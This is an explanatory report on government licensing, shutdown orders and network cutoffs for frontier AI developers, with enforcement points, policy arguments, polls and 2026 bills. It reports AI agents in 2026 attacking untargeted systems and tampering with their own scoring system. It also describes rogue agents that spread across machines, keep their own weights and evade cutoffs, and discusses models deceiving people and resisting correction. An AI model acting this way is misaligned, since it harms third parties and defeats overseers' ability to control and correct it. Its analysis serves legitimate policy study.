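# Government licensing and shutdown of AI developers, and whether the internet can be used to enforce them

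## What a licence, a shutdown order and a network cutoff are

Government licensing of artificial intelligence means that a company would need the state's permission before it trains, releases or runs the most capable AI models. Some lawmakers and researchers want such a system. Others want governments to be able to issue shutdown orders, which would require a company to stop. Both ideas concern frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define these companies by the computing power used to train a model, the model's cost, or the company's revenue. Governments would need a way to enforce either kind of rule against a company that refuses to comply. Because most people reach these models over the internet, one option is a network cutoff, which would make the service unreachable without touching the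 computers it runs on.

### The three measures

The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines a licence broadly to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission". It also counts refusing, suspending or revoking a licence as part of licensing. So a regulator that can revoke an AI company's licence has one kind of shutdown power, even if the statute doesn't call it that.

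Approval regulation, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes it, differs from an ordinary safety rule mainly in that a company must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before it may market the product. If the regulator has doubts, the product stays off the market.

A government can require licences at several stages of developing and releasing a model. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, separates acquiring hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, OpenAI would hold one to train a model there, and OpenAI would need another before customers could use the model. Smith would not wait until deployment to require a licence, because a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before its release. The campaign organisation ControlAI proposes three tiers of licence,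 with a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

A shutdown order needs no earlier licence. The current American example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The sponsor's draft, dated ten days earlier, would require large companies to be able to stop a model from answering, end user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (the file of learned numbers that is the trained model), so a shutdown could be reversed. The draft's list of measures does not mention training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a different arrangement, under which a regulator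 could stop a training run. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit risk assessments, and may eventually need approval before they start.

Licences and shutdown orders bind the company that has the model. A network cutoff usually binds someone else, such as an internet provider or a domain name registry, and leaves the company's computers running. Because it doesn't usually need the company's cooperation, a cutoff is attractive against a company that ignores orders, but the people who have to carry it out often did nothing to cause it.

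### Disclosure, audits and liability

A disclosure rule requires a developer to report but lets it carry on without waiting for an answer. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53* guide. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups these summaries with the private periodic reports under New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice.

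*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices, and verification of its safety claims, based on deep access to non-public information. The auditor has no power to permit or forbid anything. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) notes that audits "produce reports, not licenses". A system can pass an audit and still be used unlawfully.

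Liability comes later still, when a court makes a company pay for harm that has already happened. Smith says support for licensing comes from a worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe for compensation to remedy.

These categories overlap in practice. Smith would make verified testing, a form of audit, a condition of a licence. A duty to notify can become a duty to obtain approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that an unpublished US framework for frontier models, reportedly finalised in August 2026, is voluntary in name only. A rule counts as a licence only if a developer cannot lawfully go ahead after the government has said no.

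### What there is to switch off

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear what the switch would shut off. There are at least four possibilities.

Training is the process that makes a model. According to Smith, the model starts with completely random values and no capabilities, and acquires its abilities by working through enormous amounts of data. These values are called weights. A New York State Senate bill defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Training takes place inside data centres and needs little contact with the public internet once the data is there, so a network cutoff is a weak tool against it.

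Running the model, or inference, means loading the finished weights onto chips and computing a reply to each request. A "stop inference" order halts this process.

Most customers have access to a model through the company's servers. They send text through a website or a programming interface, and the servers return text. Because the customer never holds the model, the company can refuse access to one account, one country or everybody.

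Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, and anyone can then download and modify them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running a model of that size at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips, so people who can store a copy may not be able to use it.

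### One request from Paris

Suppose an employee of a Paris firm types a question into ChatGPT under a business account. The rough route the question takes is public, because OpenAI publishes a list of the contractors that handle data for its business products.

The laptop first needs a numerical address, because computers do not find each other by name. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as chatgpt.com into an address, and many organisations each keep part of it. The laptop sends its query to a resolver, a lookup server that usually belongs to the user's internet provider, although Google, Cloudflare and others run free ones. Unless the resolver has a recent copy of the answer, it works down the directory. The root zone identifies who runs .com, the .com registry lists the servers that hold the records for chatgpt.com, and those servers give the address.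 France could order French internet providers to withhold the answer, but a user could get round that in a minute by choosing another resolver. Removing the name from the .com registry would affect the whole world. An American company, Verisign, runs that registry, so the US government is best placed to order the removal.

Next the request has to cross from one network to another. The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems, each a network or group of networks under one routing policy, such as those run by a French internet provider or a cloud company. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring systems which addresses they can reach, and each one chooses a path from the announcements it receives. If a network withdraws its announcement and no other network offers a path, the rest of the internet has no route to those addresses. France could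 order its providers to discard traffic bound for particular addresses, but many unrelated websites may share an address, and they would be blocked too.

Networks often hand traffic directly to each other at an internet exchange point, a facility where many networks connect to shared equipment. A government could order the exchange's operator, which controls that equipment, to disconnect a member network. The member's traffic would probably take another route, because networks also have private links and meet at other exchanges.

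The address that the laptop obtained leads to a content delivery network, a group of servers that sit between users and a website. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* includes Cloudflare for the business products and gives the processing location as the data centre closest to the user. Such a network normally keeps copies of a site's pages around the world, but a chatbot's new answer cannot be copied in advance, so here the network screens the request and passes it on. Cloudflare is an American company with equipment in many countries. France could order it to refuse requests from French users, and the United States could order it to drop a customer altogether.

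An accident on 18 November 2025 showed the effect of losing this step. A Cloudflare failure took ChatGPT and other services offline for about five and a half hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025), which says about 20% of the world's websites use Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file in its bot-screening system. OpenAI's customers were cut off even though the fault was not in OpenAI's own computers. The routes between networks still worked, and ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that users' requests were reaching Cloudflare's servers, which returned errors.

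Cloudflare passes the request to a cloud data centre, a building owned and run by another company, where OpenAI rents computers. The hosts OpenAI lists include Microsoft, which processes data in 23 countries including France, and CoreWeave, which does so in Norway, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. A French order could close a data centre in France, but OpenAI could then answer users in Paris from Sweden. An American order to Microsoft could also affect its data centres abroad, because the company has its headquarters in the United States, though other governments might object.

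Finally the model computes an answer, which travels back to Paris. OpenAI controls this step, the only one at which anyone can disable a single model or feature without affecting the rest of the service. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the US government intervened at this step in June 2026, ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. CEPA reports that the company could not separate those users from the others, so it cut access for everyone until the government lifted the order several weeks later. France could forbid OpenAI to serve French customers, but its hold on the company is weaker because it rests mostly on what OpenAI stands to lose in France.

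### Four targets

The company in the Paris example has known premises and paying customers. The evidence on enforcement concerns four quite different targets, and success against one is poor evidence that enforcement would work against the others.

One kind of developer obeys orders, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The Kill Switch bill is written with this kind of company in mind. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would not give the Department of Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers. The company would therefore have to carry out the shutdown itself, and officials could check afterwards.

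If a foreign provider disobeys an order and has no staff, money or equipment within a government's reach, that government can act only through the resolvers, internet providers and delivery networks that serve its own residents. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading beyond the United States. If they are right, the US government will face more such providers.

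People can also run copied weights on private machines, whether they downloaded them lawfully or stole them. A network cutoff would not stop these copies from running, because a model on a computer in the next room needs no name lookup or route. The Kill Switch bill would not cover them either. The House draft applies to a company only if it offers the model to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and it exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

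The last target is an autonomous agent spread over many machines. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, over many steps. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control in ways that neither developers nor users intended, and a rogue AI as the system responsible. The paper considers the hypothetical extreme of a rogue AI that has spread or soon will spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. How easily an agent can be stopped depends partly on where its model runs. If the agent sends every decision to a model on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it by refusing its requests, however many machines it has spread to. An agent with its own copy of the weights and computers to run them on is harder to stop.

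A licence works on an obedient developer because the company wants to keep it and will accept tests and conditions to do so. A rogue agent has no licence to lose, and revoking the developer's licence does not delete the copies already running elsewhere.

A shutdown order works when the company that receives it controls every machine running the model. But if an agent has spread to other machines, those machines may belong to thousands of owners in many countries, some of whom may not know it is there.

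A network cutoff works on a commercial service because customers reach it at known domain names and IP addresses, through a few intermediaries. But an AI agent can change its addresses, and a copy with its own model weights can keep running on a disconnected machine.

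## Arguments for and against state control of AI developers

Most products reach the market without anybody's permission, and the law deals with the bad ones afterwards through recalls, fines and lawsuits. People who want governments to license AI developers think that is too late for frontier models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some failures of a frontier model could do harm that nobody could undo or pay for.
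2. The developer collects the profit from a release, while strangers bear most of the loss if it goes badly.
3. A company that holds back on its own loses customers, staff and investors to rivals that don't.
4. Governments already require permission in advance for flying passengers, selling medicines, running nuclear plants and taking deposits, and those industries still function.
5. So governments should make frontier developers show that a model is acceptably safe before they train or release it.

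The argument depends mostly on its first premise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of dangerous models, such as one that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon or one that evades human control by deceiving people. It also argues against waiting for harm to occur, because dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them, misuse is hard to prevent once the public has access, and a model can spread so quickly that a recall is impossible.

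The second premise follows almost directly from arithmetic. A company can lose no more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, any further damage costs its shareholders nothing. Evidence for the third premise comes largely from people who are in the race. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a race to the bottom that commercial incentives make worse.

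The precedents in the fourth premise are less alike than the list suggests. Medicines regulators approve products, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's later actions cannot usually make it riskier, whereas a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, because developers keep changing their systems after release and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. If they are right, testing an AI system once and then approving it, as with medicines, would give false assurance of safety.

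### The licensing debate of 2023

Licensing became a serious proposal in American politics on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included licences for advanced models.

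*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, had many contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, academics and think-tank researchers, though according to the paper not all of them endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious than Altman. They wanted governments to start by developing safety standards and getting better information about what companies were doing. They thought a licence was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

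But like Smith, they doubted that a licence to release a model would be enough. They noted the risk of theft before release, that developers use models internally first, and that some models may never go on general sale. They found two American precedents for requiring permission at the development stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

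Whether the 2023 paper's condition for licensing now holds is a matter of judgement. The best evidence that it does comes from the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the agents attacked systems nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system scoring them. This was a loss of control, though far short of a catastrophe. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents (ones pursuing aims their developers did not intend) could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by one executive with a stake in the matter, but the damage he describes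 is about the scale of harm discussed in the 2023 paper.

### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks licensing is far too permissive. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He had declined to sign that month's open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought the proposal was inadequate. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argue their case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the institute has drafted a treaty to implement a halt.

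Developers do not specify a model's goals directly. Training adjusts its weights until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a model's goals to differ from the intended ones, in ways that may go unnoticed while the model is weak. They argue that a system much more capable than people would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from correcting it, whatever its goals were. They think it would probably succeed, and that humanity would not get a chance to try again.

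The argument for a complete stop needs several premises beyond the four in the licensing argument, so somebody could accept those four and still reject a stop. One is that no test or training method now available could make such a system safe enough. Supporters of licensing and supporters of a stop disagree mainly about this premise. Licensing assumes that an applicant can pass, and a regulator can't judge a model if nobody knows what a passing one looks like. Smith, who supports licensing, wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy. But tests can improve, and the argument for a complete stop depends on the premise that they won't improve in time.

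The argument also holds only if the failure would be nearly total, because a society could learn from a very bad but survivable disaster and tighten its rules, as aviation regulators have done after crashes. The dangerous point must be near, or hard enough to recognise that waiting for a clear warning is reckless. The stop must also hold in every country that could train such a model, since on this view it makes no difference who builds it.

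Finally, the benefits given up have to be worth less than the risk avoided. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and anyone who agrees with him will expect a delay to mean more deaths from disease. Yudkowsky finds the comparison easy because he thinks the alternative is that everyone dies. For someone who puts the chance of that at, say, 2%, the comparison is hard and depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk.

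In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends heavily on how carefully companies train models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts this. Thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the systems it is trying to build. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the matter, because it fits both Yudkowsky's claim that training produces aims nobody asked for and Amodei's claim that more careful work would have prevented the attack.

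### The calls to slow down in 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that he had changed his mind over the preceding months because AI systems were beginning to help build their successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly controlled agents could do. He wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express quotes him saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

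He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could report incidents and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

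This proposal falls far short of a compulsory stop. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. The evaluators could report a broken promise, but the proposal does not let them forbid a training run. The limits on progress depend on an agreement that companies have not made. By Amodei's account, they could not make it in full without government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The plan gives governments mainly a supporting role because, he wrote, laws take time and AI is moving quickly.

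His allies may not have agreed to the same thing. Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Training would then continue, and so would the risks of theft and internal use that worried Anderljung and colleagues. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. It also notes that the timing was awkward because Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible sale of shares.

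In his November essay, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. According to thezvi, he names five elements as the minimum for an effective law and opposes any broad federal measure that would override state laws. Anthropic had already argued in an earlier policy paper that governments should have authority to intervene when a company deploys a system that presents significant risks. So the company accepts some compulsion over deployment, in defined circumstances.

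President Donald Trump rejected the September calls within two days. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes his post of 14 September, in which he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also cited competition, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports him saying that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder and said only that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

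Trump's question about bankruptcy is hard to reconcile with the most common complaint about these executives, that they want regulation to protect them from competitors. The same rule is unlikely to both bankrupt a company and protect it from competition. Which effect is more likely depends on what the rule requires and whom it covers.

### Liability and rules on uses

One reply to the case for licensing is that existing kinds of law would prevent the same harms at lower cost. Liability gives a developer a reason to take care without requiring an official to approve its plans. This works reasonably well for ordinary harms but badly for those in the first premise, because a company that would be ruined by a moderate disaster gains little by guarding against an enormous one. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy. A court also has to establish who caused the harm, which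 could be difficult if somebody ran a stolen copy of the developer's system. These weaknesses are not objections to using liability alongside licensing.

Rules on uses would regulate what people do with AI, for example in hiring or lending, instead of regulating developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this can cost more than regulating developers. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems made decisions with a material effect on someone's access to a job or a service. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

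An important objection to regulating the uses of AI instead of its development is that this puts the duty on the party least able to carry it out. A model that has learned to deceive people learned to do so in training, and a hospital or bank that buys access to it has little chance of finding out. Rules on uses still suit harms that depend on the setting, and the law already forbids many bad uses, including identity fraud. But such rules don't prevent the harms that supporters of licensing worry about most.

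### What regulators can know, and regulating companies

A regulator that grants licences has to tell a safe applicant from an unsafe one. Smith wrote that the federal government lacked expertise in machine learning, which was mostly in companies and universities. Anderljung and colleagues worried that a regulator without its own experts would come to depend on the companies' judgement. They proposed hiring specialists, and Smith also proposed giving officials money and computing power to run their own experiments. These measures would narrow the gap in expertise, but neither regulators nor companies would have the tests needed to distinguish safe applicants from unsafe ones.

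The law also has to say which developers need a licence, and lawmakers have usually done that by measuring the model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A later amendment added that the training computation must have cost over $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how quickly such a threshold became outdated. At about the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which improved when given more computing time for each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

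Counting the operations is also difficult. A law would have to specify whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, or a run that failed and restarted from a saved copy. It would also have to specify whether it covers a second model trained with less computing because it uses a better design discovered by the first. A company can choose answers to these questions that keep it just under the limit. Naming dangerous abilities in the law instead of an amount of computing creates a worse incentive, because the developer would then do best by not looking for them.

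Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The developer's duties would then cover all its risky activities, including those that rules about models miss, such as how it protects valuable algorithms from foreign spies, whether it vets employees who could sabotage its safety systems, and what it does with models it never releases. Regulating the company also removes the need to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems.

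This proposal is about whom to regulate. Its two authors deliberately leave open how strictly, and say they may disagree with each other about the details. The rules could range from only requiring the company to disclose what it is doing to something like nuclear regulation, with licences, constant inspection and security clearances. A company-based law therefore need not involve a licence, though a licensing law could use their threshold.

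They address two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached the $1 billion threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, employment and bankruptcy law, and that with perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier, the attempt would be obvious. The second objection is that if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, many developers below the threshold will have them. They admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure, and doubt that strict limits on possessing models would work without close international cooperation.

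Regulating companies helps with the problem of knowledge but doesn't solve it. An inspector can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, secured its weights and gave its risk officer real authority without first deciding whether a particular model is safe. Bank supervisors do something similar. But a well-run company could pass every inspection and still release a dangerous model, because good procedures don't guarantee that anyone understands what they are supposed to control.

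### Incumbents, foreign rivals and the power of the state

Licensing could entrench the companies that already lead. Large firms can more easily afford lawyers, tests and paperwork than new ones can, and they have more influence over how officials write the rules. Smith warned that excessive requirements could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of regulatory capture for advocating regulation, and Altman's testimony in 2023 attracted the same suspicion. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. His change suggests that a leading company does not always want licences.

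A high spending threshold answers part of the objection. A start-up that spends $20 million a year would have no duties under a $1 billion rule, and a company that can spend $1 billion on research can afford compliance staff. The cost of computing probably keeps more newcomers out of frontier AI development than a licence would. But large companies could still shape the rules once they exist. Anderljung and colleagues suggest the usual protections, including a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they oversaw, rotation of staff, and the involvement of a wide range of groups in rule-making. These protections make regulatory capture less likely in any industry but don't rule it out.

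A strict national rule might also send development abroad. This risk is lowest for a licence to sell, since a foreign company would need the same licence to serve American customers openly. It is higher for a licence to train, because a developer could build its data centres elsewhere, and highest for a complete stop in one country. Amodei attaches conditions to his own plan because of this risk. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to prevent Chinese developers from stealing American models or training their own on the outputs without permission.

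How long one country can slow down without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. If the United States is six months ahead, taking Amodei's extra year or two would lose that lead unless China slowed down too. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the size of the American lead as an open question. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind that the West could pace its development and keep its advantage. He also quotes China's *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI development. Chip controls that protect the American lead during a slowdown therefore make it harder to persuade China to join one. Yudkowsky proposes solving this with a treaty, and his argument depends on it.

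The last objection is that a government able to refuse a licence could use that power to pressure a company on matters unrelated to safety. Officials could hint that approval would come faster if a chatbot were kinder about the president, and a company with billions invested in an unreleased model might agree without going to court. The licensing of aircraft and medicines offers little guidance here, because those products don't answer questions about politics. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are open to quite strict oversight, list authoritarian capture among the risks that regulation could make worse.

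Supporters can reply that without state control, the power stays with a few unelected executives. The statute can also limit the government's power by listing the grounds for refusing a licence, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, giving companies a quick appeal to a court and making emergency orders expire. These protections are worth having, but they slow the regulator down, and Smith thought speed might be the most important quality an AI regulator could have. The risk of abuse is probably the hardest objection to answer, because a licence works by making the company depend on the government's permission, and an official could exploit that dependence.

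### What the polls asked

Polls can show whether people are worried about AI and how much they care about it compared with other issues. Both affect what legislators will risk, though neither shows whether licensing would work. Poll results also depend heavily on the exact wording of the question.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. In the survey, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. The share who thought it was developing too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. However, almost nobody opposes human control, and the question did not mention its possible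 drawbacks.

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety got 76% and innovation 12%, and even among Republicans safety got 73%. The result shows which word people prefer when they must pick one. In Labow's survey, people rated each goal separately, and respondents from both parties also gave weight to promoting innovation.

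Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on 22 September, found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI, but "regulation" covers everything from a disclosure form to a ban. Polls differed on which party benefits from the issue. Rasmussen gave Democrats a significant advantage, while Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll from the week before that gave Republicans a small one. In Labow's survey the parties were nearly level, and the largest group, 39%, trusted neither.

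The most quoted figure comes from an exit poll for the midterm elections of 3 November, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* says the national voter poll included about 75,000 interviews by phone and online before the election and 25,000 at polling places in 15 states, which several news organisations shared.

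The figure is weaker evidence about AI safety than it seems. It combines two answers, and only about a quarter of voters called AI "crucial", according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). Voters could also name many factors, and about nine in ten said the cost of living was crucial or major. When voters in the poll had to choose the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

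It is also unclear what the question asked about, since Crowell & Moring describe its subject as AI and data centres, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes it as AI data centres. People oppose data centres for many reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed building one in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. CBS did find that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also tended to oppose data centres, but a vote against data centres is still poor evidence of support for licensing the companies that rent them.

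The poll questions closest to licensing are old. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and an April 2023 survey in which 70% did. Both were conducted before Congress had a licensing bill, and before most Americans had an AI service they could lose if the government refused a license or ordered a shutdown.

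## What the proposed laws and treaties would do

By late November 2026, three of the main American proposals for controlling AI developers were bills before Congress. A fourth was an outline that its sponsor had not yet turned into a bill, and two campaign organisations had published their own plans, including a draft treaty. An outline is easier to support than a bill because it can leave out the definitions and procedures that determine whom a law covers.

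### Where each proposal stands

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. Congress, 2026). That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan outlined a rewrite of the bill in November but has not published its text.

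Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It too remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released the National AI Charter Act on 1 October. Despite its name, it is a framework that nobody has introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

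ControlAI proposes its three licences in a policy plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its draft international agreement in November 2025, and no government has adopted it.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What triggers action | Who decides | What must stop | Penalty | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies selling access to a system that cost over $100 million in computing and earned at least $500 million last year | A serious incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Some or all use of the system | Up to $20 million a day | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
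| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Development, release or internal use | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Expedited hearing; court review of a final order |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Any person or entity | Building superintelligence, or other advanced AI before rules exist | A new federal department | All work on superintelligence; other advanced development for a time | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | None in the sponsors' summary |
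| National AI Charter | "AI companies", undefined | Operating without a charter, or releasing a high-risk system without approval | Congress for large companies, a new authority for small ones | The company's business, or the release | Civil penalties, amount unspecified | Unspecified |
| ControlAI licences | Developers, data centres and some companies building on licensed models | Lack of a licence | A national regulator | The unlicensed activity | Unspecified | Unspecified |
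| MIRI agreement | Countries that join | Training above a fixed amount of computing, or banned research | Member governments and a joint body | The training or research | Escalating measures against a country | Dispute procedure between governments |

### From licences to shutdown powers

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a licensing framework of about a page in September 2023. An independent body would have licensed companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. The body could also have audited them. The senators also wanted to let victims sue AI companies and to restrict transfers of advanced models to China and Russia. The framework never became a licensing statute.

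Hawley's later bill, S. 2938, focused on testing. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a mandatory programme to test the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behaviour, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Companies that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

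Under both of the bipartisan House bills of 2026, a company could train and release a model without a licence or prior approval, and a cabinet secretary could step in later. If officials are slow or undecided, the company can carry on. Shutdown powers therefore suit people who expect most releases to be harmless and officials to notice the harmful ones in time.

### A worked example under the AI Kill Switch Act

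Suppose a company used $150 million worth of computing to develop an AI system. It sells access through a programming interface and earned $600 million from the system last year. A customer lets the system manage payments. On 1 March, the company learns that the system has made unintended transfers, causing $120 million in losses.

The bill clearly covers the company. The U.S. House of Representatives draft sets the cost threshold at $100 million and values computing at American cloud rates, so a company cannot avoid the bill by using its own cheap chips. The system also meets the $500 million revenue test, but that test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If "such technology" in the draft means a single system, the bill would not cover a model released in January until the following January, because the model would have no revenue from the year before. If the phrase means all of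 a company's systems above the cost threshold, an established developer could not avoid the bill this way. The Secretary must update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and could settle the question then.

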